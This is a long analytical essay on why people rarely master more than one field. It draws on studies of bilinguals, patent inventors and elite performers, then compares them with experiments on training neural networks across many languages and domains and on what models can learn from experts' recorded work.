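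Comparing common and rare words can help distinguish these explanations. An English speaker has said "dog" so often that half as much practice would hardly slow her down, but it would slow her down on a rare word like "thimble". If bilinguals are slow because they use each language less, they should be slowed most on rare words. If competition is the cause, they should be slowed at least as much on common words, because the Spanish word for "dog" is also very common and should compete strongly with the English one.

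Gollan, Montoya and colleagues (2008) ran this test in *More use almost always means a smaller frequency effect*, asking monolinguals and Spanish-English bilinguals to name pictures. The bilinguals were slower than the monolinguals, and slower in their weaker language than in their stronger one. Both gaps were larger for rare words, as Gollan's explanation predicts. *Bilingualism and Naming in MCI and Alzheimer's Disease* also describes the bilingual disadvantage as greatest for rare words.

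The prediction that rare words suffer more depends on an extra assumption, though. *The Bilingual Disadvantage in Speech Understanding in Noise* explains that the effect of word frequency is logarithmic, so a change in frequency matters more for rare words. This is true if every word loses the same number of uses. But a bilingual loses roughly the same share of each word's uses, so 10,000 might become 5,000 and 10 become 5. Those losses are equal on a logarithmic scale, so bilinguals should slow down equally on both words. Rare words suffer more only if people also reach a speed that further practice barely improves, and reach it with common words first, which is plausible.

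*Capturing multiple interaction effects in L1 and L2 object-naming reaction times* reports a result that fits Gollan's hypothesis less well. People named objects faster in their second language, which for most of them was German and was presumably the one they now used more. According to the hypothesis, more use should have narrowed the gap in naming speed between common and rare words in that language, but the gap was wider. Extra use may speed up common words first and rare ones later. That would make the result consistent with the hypothesis, but it would also make the hypothesis hard to refute, because either a wider or a narrower gap could then be a sign of more practice.

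Verbal fluency, or how many words someone can list in a category, was lower in bilinguals who knew their other language better, even after the analysis allowed for how well they knew the language of the test. This may reflect less practice in the test language rather than interference from the other one. Someone who speaks excellent Spanish may have spent less of her life speaking English, and a general English test might not pick up all of the difference.

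The evidence of competition is better when people have to switch between languages. In experiments that mix two languages, bilinguals often name pictures more slowly in their first language than in their second, even when they have just used the first. *Investigating the modulation of active preparation and passive dissipation* describes the usual interpretation, that speakers hold back the first language so they can use the second. Lack of practice can't easily explain the slower naming, because people have normally used their first language more. But in one such study the effect disappeared when people used one language at a time. As with the car experts who had trouble with faces, the competition seems to last only while a person is using both skills.

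Vocabulary size seems to suffer less than speed. Bylund, Antfolk and colleagues (2022), in *Does bilingualism come with linguistic costs?*, pooled studies of how many words bilinguals can produce. They found a deficit only in second languages, and it was larger for people who had started late. They found none in people who had learned both languages from birth, or in the mother tongue of people who had learned a second language later. However, *Second language experience modulates word retrieval effort in bilinguals* cites several studies in which early bilinguals knew fewer words even in their stronger language. If the pooled result is right, a child can hear much less of a language than a monolingual does and still acquire a normal vocabulary, perhaps because monolinguals hear most words far more often than they need to learn them.

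Practising one field may even help somewhat with learning another. *More Limitations to Monolingualism* reports that bilinguals typically learn new words as well as monolinguals or better, even though the extra words they know could get in the way. Knowing two languages may have made them better at learning words, though people who grow up with two languages can differ from others in many ways.

On balance, the evidence from bilinguals favours lack of time as the explanation. One brain can hold two languages, and most of the disadvantage seems to come from lack of practice or temporary competition between the languages. The evidence also suggests that mastering two things isn't rare when daily life provides the practice. A shop assistant in Barcelona keeps up both Catalan and Spanish by going to work, whereas a cardiologist who had learned contract law would have to keep it up in the evenings.

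### More to learn, narrower experts

Each inventor has to spend time learning, and the amount they need to know keeps growing. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argues that inventors can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower part of their subject. Those who specialise more narrowly then need partners. Jones's example is the microprocessor, which began as Ted Hoff's idea. Hoff and Stan Mazor worked on the design, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

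Jones, an economist, tested the argument on 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. He also found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors on a public website. Among inventors who first patented between 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade.

Jones measured specialisation by counting how often lone inventors changed technological area from one patent to the next. He left out teams because a specialist who works with different colleagues can contribute to patents in many areas. By this measure, specialisation increased by about 6% per decade, and in 34 of 36 technological categories lone inventors became less likely to switch areas.

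Jones also estimated how much knowledge lay behind each patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In areas where patents drew on more knowledge, teams were larger and lone inventors changed area less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But the age at first patent hardly varied, and was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. Jones explains this by arguing that people choose careers partly by how long the training takes. If inventing drugs required many more years of study than inventing amusement devices for the same reward, fewer people would choose to do it. Inventors in areas that require more knowledge therefore study for about as long as everyone else, but specialise more narrowly.

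This trend fits a limit on time well. The amount to learn grew, and people responded mostly by learning a smaller part of it. Inventors' brains can't have changed much in 25 years, so the growth of knowledge explains the trend better than any change in the learner. But a brain with a fixed capacity would also hold a shrinking share of a growing subject, so the trend doesn't show that time is the limit. The rising age at first patent slightly favours time, since longer study would achieve little if inventors had no room left for what they learned.

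The data also have weaknesses. Jones found birth dates for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and that quarter wasn't a random sample. Some inventors may also have specialised because their employers wanted them to. Moving between patent categories is usually a much smaller step than moving from cardiology to law.

### The cost of changing direction

In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Jones, Ryan Hill and others later measured how far millions of papers and patents departed from their authors' earlier work. The further people moved, the less impact their new work had. This penalty appeared in nearly every area of science and technology and grew over five decades, as one would expect if there was more and more to learn in each area.

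A researcher who moves to a new area may be cited less because she has had less time to learn it than the people already working there. She may also be cited less because few of them know her, so they may overlook a paper they would have cited from a familiar author. If the gap in citations shrank over the years, that wouldn't show which explanation was right, because she would gain knowledge and reputation together.

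Two of the findings suggest that lack of knowledge is at least part of the explanation. Patents that departed further from an inventor's earlier work also did worse in the market, where the inventor's standing among academics presumably matters less. And researchers who had moved far from their earlier work made less use of established combinations of earlier knowledge, as we would expect of people who don't yet know the literature well. Judgments of the papers by specialists who couldn't see the authors' names would be more convincing.

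People may also change direction because their old work has stalled, and someone who has run out of ideas might do badly anywhere. Hill and his colleagues therefore looked at unexpected events that pushed or drew researchers into new areas, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a substantial penalty.

None of this is evidence that expertise in one field interferes with learning another. A virologist may do better work on a new virus than an economist who has just turned to the subject, but she has spent far longer studying viruses, which could explain the difference.

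### Early practice in other disciplines

Some evidence suggests that practice in other fields helps. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) combined 19 datasets on 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, composers and chess players. Two of the co-authors, Hambrick and Macnamara, had previously criticised Ericsson's claims about deliberate practice.

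World-class athletes had practised their main sport less, and other sports more, than athletes who were only among the best in their country. They had taken part in an average of two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Among junior athletes, by contrast, the best performers had concentrated on one sport. The table gives the differences between the best adults and those just below them in standard deviations, except for music, where the figure reflects how successful a composer's operas were.

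| Discipline | More practice in other disciplines | Slower early progress |
|---|---|---|
| Athletics | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Science | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Music | 0.39 | no data |
| Chess | no data | 0.56 |

"Other disciplines" means something different in each row. For scientists it includes other sciences, other professions, arts and crafts, while for composers it means music in other genres. In a study of 911 operas by 59 composers, an opera tended to be more successful if its composer had written more music of all kinds before it, but less successful if he had written more operas of the same genre.

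Güllich and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Children who try several disciplines have a better chance of finding one that suits them. They may become better learners because they meet more varied tasks and teaching methods. They are also less likely to get injured, burn out or end up stuck in a discipline they no longer enjoy.

Only becoming a better learner would involve transfer. A girl who tries swimming and gymnastics before discovering that she is a natural rower may have chosen well without carrying anything over from either. Güllich and colleagues also say that the other disciplines needn't resemble the main one, whereas similar sports should help most if the benefit came from shared content. But finding the right sport may not be the whole explanation. In an earlier analysis of athletes, Güllich (2021) found that games young people organised for themselves made almost no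 difference to later performance, although such games would presumably also help a child discover what she is good at.

There may be no benefit to explain. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes Michel Nivard's criticism of the finding that the best adults had done worse than their rivals when young. He calls the finding "the mechanical consequence of selection".

A small example shows how selection could produce such a result. Each of 100 players gets a score from 1 to 3 as a child and another as an adult. At each level, 20 players keep the same score. Eight players make each possible one-point move (1 to 2, 2 to 1, 2 to 3 and 3 to 2), and four make each possible two-point move (1 to 3 and 3 to 1). Players who scored 3 as children average 2.5 as adults, compared with 2.0 for those who scored 2, so a higher childhood score predicts a higher adult score.

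Now suppose that researchers see only players whose two scores add up to at least 5. Everyone in this group who scored 2 as a child must have scored 3 as an adult. Those who scored 3 as children can get in with an adult score of 2, so their adult scores average only 2.7, which makes early success look like a disadvantage.

The example works because both scores affect who gets into the group, an assumption that a reader states explicitly in a comment on The Common Reader. Most of the comparisons by Güllich and colleagues select people by their adult results alone. If the group in the example had included everyone with an adult score of 2 or 3, the players who scored 3 as children would have averaged 2.7 as adults, against 2.3 for the rest. But early results can affect selection indirectly, because coaches and academies encourage promising children to stay in a sport, while less promising ones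 may stay only if they are improving unusually fast.

*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint with simulations and real data from chess and athletics, concludes that selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of an early advantage. The size of this distortion depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. Güllich and colleagues had argued that two other statistical explanations, a narrow range of performance and the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme, could not turn a positive relationship into a negative one. That seems right, but their argument doesn't cover selection that depends on both early and adult results.

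Their own figures also show that early success strongly predicts later success in the population as a whole. Young athletes who reached international junior championships were about 49 times as likely as other athletes to reach international senior ones. More than 70% of senior internationals had still not reached the junior championships, because the group that hadn't was so much larger.

The chess result is based on very few people. The 15 players who had ranked in the world's top three peaked 48 Elo points above the nine who had ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points below them at age fourteen. One or two prodigies in the smaller group could account for much of the difference at fourteen.

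It is therefore uncertain whether early practice in other disciplines helps. But many of the world's best performers practised other disciplines for years, which would be surprising if this seriously interfered with their main one.

### People who master several fields

Most of those athletes presumably never mastered their other sports, and scientists with hobbies may not have mastered them either. In *Arts Foster Scientific Success* (2008), Robert Root-Bernstein and his colleagues found that Nobel laureates were more likely to pursue an art or craft than members of Britain's Royal Society or America's National Academy of Sciences. Those members were more likely to do so than ordinary scientists or the general public. According to Güllich and colleagues, laureates had two such hobbies on average.

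Part of the difference may come from the records, since people write more about Nobel laureates and are more likely to mention that they played the violin. The hobbies may also have done nothing for the science, because people with plenty of energy, money or curiosity could be more likely both to have hobbies and to succeed as scientists. Still, the hobbies evidently didn't stop these scientists from reaching the top. This can be compatible with the time account, because if people can manage only about four hours of demanding practice a day, an evening of painting needn't take time away from physics, provided it is restful enough.

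Yoshiharu Habu is a much clearer case of mastery. In 1996 he became the first person to hold all seven major titles in shogi (Japanese chess) at once. He also took up Western chess as a sideline and earned the FIDE Master title, which requires a rating of 2,300. That is above the 2,200 that counted as mastery in the Argentinian study, though well below grandmaster level. He went on winning major shogi titles for another two decades, so chess can't have harmed his shogi much.

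Shogi and chess have much in common, including checkmate and the way the rook and bishop move. But shogi players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, which leads to very different positions. Habu probably carried over some of his skill at searching through moves, and perhaps some of his general understanding of attack and defence. Without a record of how many hours he spent on chess, we can't tell whether he learned it faster than an equally gifted beginner would have. He may also be exceptionally quick at learning any board game.

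Habu's case shows that at least one human brain can hold two demanding skills at a high level, but it doesn't explain why so few people have two. He had little to gain from becoming a chess grandmaster, since he already had a successful career in shogi, and most experts are in a similar position. To find out what stops people, researchers would need to know how many seriously attempted a second field, how many hours they practised it, and whether their first skill got worse. Biographies of polymaths aren't enough, because they leave out the people who tried and gave up.

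## What happens when one network is trained on many fields

Developers know exactly how much a network has trained on each field, whereas nobody recorded how many hours Habu gave to chess. Developers can also give a network far more practice than any person gets. If people master few fields because they lack time, a network trained on many fields should become as good at each as a network trained on that field alone. If capacity or interference is the limit, it should fall short of those single-field networks however long it trains. On the content account, it will do well only in the fields it has practised, and each new field will take about as many examples as the first.

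A network that did well in fifty fields would fit both the time account and the content account. It would also show that the fields don't conflict, because at least one kind of learner could hold them all. It would only suggest that a brain could do the same with enough time, since a brain stores and changes its connections differently from a network.

### How much a parameter holds

To measure how much knowledge a network can store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used a program to invent up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. The program chose each fact from a list of known length, so the information in it can be calculated in bits. One of 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16 bits, one of 300 universities about 8, and all five facts about a person about 47. They trained networks on short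 biographies containing these facts, then used the networks' accuracy to work out how many bits the networks must have stored.

Networks of many sizes and designs stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when each appeared 100 times. When seven eighths of the training text was irrelevant, networks that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the irrelevant text. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text raised this to about half.

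Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much networks could memorise. They trained small networks, with between 80,000 and 6.9 million parameters, on random strings of symbols. These contain no patterns, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. As the researchers added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

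Ordinary text gave a different result. Networks memorised particular passages until they were full, but when trained on still more text, they memorised less and relied more on general patterns. So a network that runs out of room can still learn, and the lack of room may even push it to generalise.

The number of bits a network stores per parameter depends on the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for networks that memorised random labels. The table applies each figure to a network with a trillion parameters, on the assumption that a field takes 80 million bits, the larger of the two earlier estimates for a chess master.

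| What the network stores | Bits per parameter | Total bits | Fields that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 3.6 trillion | 45,000 |
| Facts repeated 1,000 times | 2 | 2 trillion | 25,000 |
| Facts repeated 100 times | 1 | 1 trillion | 12,500 |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 0.8 trillion | 10,000 |
| Facts repeated 100 times, amid junk | 0.05 | 50 billion | 625 |

A trillion parameters is a realistic size. Most leading developers don't publish the size of their models, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates it from how many obscure facts the models can recall. It puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters. That range is very wide, and it comes from a preprint by a single author at a company, but even the low end is above a trillion.

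### Would every specialty need a bigger network than the brain?

A person has about 100 trillion synapses and usually becomes expert in only one field, so one might object that deep expertise in every specialty could take many more than 100 trillion parameters.

The storage figures make this unlikely. At two bits each, 100 trillion parameters would hold 200 trillion bits, enough for 2.5 million fields the size of chess. Even if a typical field took a hundred times as much room as chess, 25,000 fields would fit. The objection also depends on one field using up most of a brain, but the earlier estimates suggest that it uses a tiny fraction.

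The calculation has a serious gap, though, because Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts. A cardiologist also needs skills, such as noticing what is wrong with a scan, and nobody has measured how many parameters such a skill takes. The figure of 80 million bits is also a rough estimate.

Some evidence suggests that better training can fit the same reasoning ability into a smaller network, but that an arbitrary fact still takes up as much room as before. Li asked 201 models roughly 1,300 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the work of little-known computer scientists. Among models whose size is public, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. On tests of reasoning, however, other researchers have found that small models are quickly catching up with larger, older ones.

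Expertise includes a great many such facts. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the specialty and one work by a researcher with 10 to 50 citations. A specialist probably knows dozens of colleagues like that. But these researchers' names appear rarely in the training text, so the model may have seen them too few times to learn the facts, rather than lacked the capacity to store them.

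### Many languages in one network

Even in a network with enough room for many fields, the fields might interfere with one another. Researchers first studied such interference closely with languages. In 2019, Alexis Conneau and colleagues described the "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages to a network of fixed size eventually makes it worse at each of them.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how strong the curse is. They ran 774 training experiments on networks with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters, using text in more than 400 languages. Their measure was the loss, which is lower when a network predicts text better. They fitted this formula:

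loss = minimum + A × K^0.11 ÷ N^α + B × K^−0.04 ÷ D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text in each language. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The exponent 0.11 means that more languages require a somewhat larger network. The exponent −0.04 means that each language then needs slightly less text of its own, because the network learns something useful from the other languages.

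According to the formula, a network can handle four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them if it has 1.4 times as many parameters and trains on 2.74 times as much text, which is 32% less text per language. Four separate networks would need four times the parameters and four times the text. If the formula also held for larger increases, sixteen times as many languages would need only about twice the parameters.

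So the curse is real but mild, and it gets milder as networks grow. That suggests part of it comes from limited capacity.

Longpre and colleagues also trained networks on equal amounts of two languages. On average the two languages slightly hindered each other, but less so when they shared a script, and some close relatives, such as Spanish and Portuguese, helped each other. Related languages have more in common, so this result fits the content account better than the idea that interference comes mainly from confusing similar things. If it did, related languages should have hindered each other most.

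Languages may be an unusually easy case, because people use all of them to talk about much the same world. Cardiology and contract law have less in common than Spanish and Portuguese do.

### Practising several fields at once

Reinforcement learning resembles deliberate practice, so this stage of training allows a closer comparison with people. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used it to train two networks from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The problems came from six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables. They trained some copies of each network on 3,000 problems from a single field, and another copy on all 18,000.

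The generalist network got as much practice in each field as the specialist networks did, which is hard to arrange with people. It did about as well as the specialists, and sometimes better, so any interference between fields was no larger than the transfer between them. Cheng and colleagues warn that this might change with more fields, or more varied ones.

Training on one field also improved performance in some others. Mathematics, programming and science improved with training on other fields, while the remaining three fields each improved mainly with training on that same field. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the networks' earlier training had already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice in reasoning helped them use it. Performance improved less on hard problems than on easy ones, even in mathematics and programming.

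If they are right, much of the apparent transfer happens because practice with logic puzzles makes the network better at using the mathematics it had already learned, not because new skill passes from one field to another. A person who had read mathematics textbooks but never tried an exercise might benefit from logic puzzles in the same way.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a smaller Qwen network with 4 billion parameters. After training it to imitate 14 million worked examples, the researchers used reinforcement learning to produce five specialists and one generalist. They also combined the specialists by training a single network to imitate each specialist in that specialist's field. The table gives scores out of 100 on one test per field.

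| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist in that field | Combined specialists | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 51.3 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| Programming | 52.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.7 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| Following instructions | 38.4 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| Using software tools | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |

The generalist beat the specialists in three of the five fields and did slightly worse in the other two. It had about half as much training in each field, because it trained for 1,000 steps across all five, while each specialist trained for 400 steps on one. It scored 4.15 points higher, on average across nine tests, than specialists trained for only 200 steps each. That is good evidence of transfer, at least between these fields and at this size.

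The mathematics specialist even outscored the science specialist in science, 58.5 to 53.8. The researchers think the science questions may depend more on calculation and logic than on knowledge of science. If so, the two fields share more of what the test measures than one might expect.

Some transfer may be even more superficial. For *CrossTrace*, Bouras (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write scientific hypotheses from worked examples. A version trained half on biomedicine and half on computer science scored over 99% as high as versions trained on a single field with the same total number of examples. But all the trained versions always followed the required format, which the original model never did, so much of what they learned may have been how to lay out an answer.

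### When the order matters

People seldom learn five fields at once. They usually finish one before starting another, which is much harder for networks. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen network on 5,000 problems from each field, either one field at a time or all mixed together. The table shows the percentage of test questions the network answered correctly.

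| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each field alone | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 | not trained |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 | not trained |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

The network lost much of its science when it learned mathematics afterward, but learning science after mathematics did no harm. Limited capacity can't explain the loss, because the network was the same size in every row and could hold all three fields when the problems were mixed. The later training interfered with what the network had already learned, and the researchers could largely avoid this by changing the order or mixing the problems.

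In the worst sequence, logic came last, so forgetting can't explain its low score. Earlier training seems to have made logic harder to learn. The logic score was also lower, at 80.5, when logic came straight after science.

Some of the network's gains and losses on the science test may reflect changes in how often it answered in the right form. The test offers four answers to each question, so guessing would get 25%, yet the network started at only about 10%, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer.

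In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) looked for where such damage happens. They trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming, mathematics, general question answering and creative writing, in turn. Its mathematics score rose to 66.5 after the mathematics stage, then fell to 57.7 by the end of training. Its programming and question-answering scores hardly fell.

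Training in each field noticeably changed only a small share of the network's parameters, and different fields mostly changed different parts of the network. But mathematics and question answering used many of the same parts when the model ran, so a change made for one could disrupt the other, even in parts that training for mathematics had changed little.

A short refresher in mathematics brought the score back to 66.0 and left the other fields nearly as good as before. Undoing some of the changes from question-answering training, in just under a tenth of the network, recovered 57% of the mathematics lost at that stage without new training. So most of the lost skill was still there or easy to restore. The refresher resembles the upkeep that people need, except that the network lost its skill through other training rather than the passage of time. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only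 once, so the smaller differences may be chance, but a model from another family showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

These networks had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than Li's estimates for the leading models. Larger networks should have less trouble with capacity. It is less clear whether a bad training order would also harm them less, since limited capacity didn't cause the damage in these experiments.

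### Specialists against generalists

A generalist that matches specialists with the same amount of practice might still lose to a specialist with much more practice in its field. Cheng and colleagues compared their 32-billion-parameter generalist with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained mainly for mathematics. The specialist solved 47.5% of the problems from a mathematics competition and the generalist solved 34.9%, but on a type of logic puzzle the specialist scored 0.5% and the generalist 45.2%. This looks much like the trade-off for the man who divided his time between chess and law, and the amount of practice is enough to explain it.

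With enough training, a general model can overtake a specialized one. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a system OpenAI prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It wrote 10,000 solutions to each part of a problem and chose among them using a complicated strategy that people had designed for the contest. OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a more general model. It wrote 1,000 solutions per problem, chose among them by a much simpler method, and scored above the gold-medal threshold within the contest's limit of 50 submissions.

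The later model needed less help from people, but it had learned to write and check code through large-scale reinforcement learning. Its success shows that training on programming can replace hand-made strategies, but not that the model's skill came from other fields. It was also a newer model, and a specialist built from it might have done better still.

Contest-specific methods remained useful for other models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. Their system, which was specific to the contest, had the model write many programs, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted programs from them in turn.

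Most human specialists also rely on tools and procedures that other people designed for their field. A generalist network with such procedures for each field could presumably act as many specialists in turn, if it had also trained enough on each one. The written record of experts' work may not contain enough to train on, but that is a separate problem.

### People and networks on the same task

People may not share the trouble that networks have with learning tasks in sequence. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) write in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* that people can learn several tasks one after another with little interference but do worse when they practise them all together, while standard networks do the opposite.

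Flesch and colleagues made a network behave more like a person by changing how it learned. They let its signal about the current task fade slowly, so the network confused tasks that alternated quickly. They also added a learning rule that linked each task to its own set of units, which protected the old task while the network learned the new one. If brains do something similar, a cardiologist who studies law should forget less cardiology than an ordinary network would under the same training.

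Holton and colleagues (2025) compared people and networks on the same tasks. As *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) explains, each learner had to place six plants on a circular dial, with one position for summer and another for winter. A rule linked the two, so a learner who knew it could work out a plant's position in one season from its position in the other. The learner practised with one set of plants, then a new set, and then returned to the first.

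The design measures both transfer and interference. If the old rule helps with the new plants, the learner should place them accurately in winter from the start. If the second task interferes with the first, the learner should mistakenly apply the second rule when returning to the original plants.

Holton and colleagues found that when the two rules were alike, people and networks learned the second more easily but were then more likely to confuse it with the first. A task with six plants and a dial is far simpler than a profession. But if the same holds for whole fields, a cardiologist would learn a neighbouring branch of medicine more quickly than law, and would be more likely to confuse it with what she already knew.

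## What models learn from the recorded work of experts

The networks in those experiments practised on problems with known answers. In most fields, developers mainly have work that experts have produced, such as court judgments, case reports, textbooks and the moves of chess games. Little of this work records the practice that made them experts. A published game by Magnus Carlsen contains the moves he played, but not the ones he rejected or the lost games that taught him to reject them. A model can learn a field from such material only if it can infer the skill from the results.

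### What experts leave out

Experts use textbooks and lectures to explain how they work, but they leave out a great deal, even when they try to be complete. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons as they taught junior doctors to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three had a reputation as outstanding teachers and were told to think aloud and mention every step and decision. An interviewer later went through each film with the surgeon and asked about the thinking behind it, a method called cognitive task analysis. The researchers used these interviews to list 26 essential steps and a separate set of decisions, then checked how many the surgeons had mentioned while teaching.

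| Surgeon | Said what to do | Explained how to do it | Mentioned the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% of steps | 50% of steps | 43% of decisions |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues think that skills become automatic with practice, so experts lose conscious access to what they do. Some of the gaps probably have a simpler explanation. The 26 steps include getting the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which a surgeon might leave out because everyone in the room knows them. The list also came from interviews with the same three surgeons, because the researchers found no agreed standard.

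*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a similar study of an emergency opening of the windpipe through the neck. The surgeons who taught the procedure left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions on a list based partly on interviews with three other surgeons. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary tube into the main artery of the thigh. Those who described it without help left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions.

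This figure has since become a general rule. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, write that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe any complex task. That may be right, but the three studies of surgery involved only about twenty surgeons. Contract lawyers might omit fewer, since they explain their reasoning in words every day.

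Experts can also be wrong about what they do. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, studied how researchers explained their own thinking as they designed simulated experiments and analysed the data. Their explanations were largely inaccurate, and errors were more frequent when the thinking was more abstract. A model that learned from such explanations might learn a method that nobody uses.

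### Which gaps more text can fill

A model trains on many accounts of the same procedure, so one surgeon's account may include decisions that another forgot to mention. If each surgeon left out a random 70% of the decisions, ten accounts together would miss only about 3% of them (0.7^10). But if surgeons leave out decisions because those decisions have become automatic, most will tend to leave out the same ones, and a thousand accounts might cover few more decisions than ten.

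Experts also describe more of what they do when an interviewer prompts them. In the windpipe study, the surgeons described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting, which still left out a third. People who learn from these fuller accounts do better too. LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis* quotes a review by Clark, Feldon and others of a course on finding faults in radar systems, in which students on a version based on such interviews solved more than twice as many faults as students on the old course. Developers could presumably pay experts for the same kind of interview and train models on the transcripts.

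People who sort chicks by sex show how much a text can add and where it stops helping. Professionals look at each day-old bird for about half a second and get more than 98% right. They learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work, and took two or three months to reach 95%. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed a man who had sorted 55 million chicks and asked him to circle the parts that mattered in some pictures. They then wrote a one-page instruction sheet explaining where to find a tiny bump and that it looks round in males and pointed or flat in females.

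People with no experience got 60.5% of 18 pictures right before reading the sheet and 84% a minute later, while five professionals got 72%. The pictures mostly showed rare and difficult birds, and the professionals were used to live chicks, which they could press gently to see the shape better. None of the professionals remembered ever seeing a diagram like the one on the sheet, so their training had left out a useful rule that a page of text could teach. But reading a page would not enable anyone to sort 960 live birds an hour, as the professionals did at their fastest, because that takes practice and someone to point out mistakes.

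A model can also learn things that no expert has put into words, as long as the record contains what the expert saw and what happened next. For example, a model could learn which features of a heart scan matter by training on scans paired with what surgeons later found, even if every cardiologist explained those features badly.

Imitating experts also gives a model few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, because experts rarely get into the kind of trouble that beginners do. If a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time but never recovers from an error, it will complete 82% of tasks with 20 steps but only 13% of tasks with 200. More recordings of faultless work would do little to fix this. The model has to attempt the task itself and find out where it went wrong, which reinforcement learning allows when a program can grade the result.

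### Fields with little skill to record

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) uses research on human experts to predict what AI expertise will be like. On this view, experts rely on mental representations that let them recognise a situation and see at once what to do. One example is a fire officer whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The room was too hot and too quiet, and the water had little effect. He ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he didn't know about. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. The reasons emerged only in a later interview, so a report written that night would not have included them.

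Sotala argues that AI systems can't calculate every possibility either, so they must learn which features of a situation predict what will happen. Machine learning already works this way. He also knows of no serious alternative theory of expertise, so he assumes that the abilities of future systems will depend "at least in part" on such learned models. The 2016 draft of the paper didn't include that qualification.

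The weaker claim is easier to defend. Chess programs depend less on recognising patterns than people do, but even they need some way to judge the positions they reach. The lack of a rival theory is a weak argument by itself. The argument also leaves open how specific the learned patterns must be. A model might learn one pattern for weighing evidence and use it in both cardiology and law, or might learn a separate one for each.

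If expertise consists of learned patterns, a field must have patterns to learn, and its experts must have learned them. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose members researchers agreed performed well or badly. Weather forecasters, chess masters, accountants and test pilots were among those who performed well, while clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers were among those who performed badly. Weather forecasters face much the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas an intelligence analyst may face a different problem each time and never find out.

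A model that learned only to write like an experienced stockbroker would therefore gain a style and a good deal of background knowledge but little ability to pick stocks, and training it on the writing of more stockbrokers wouldn't improve that ability.

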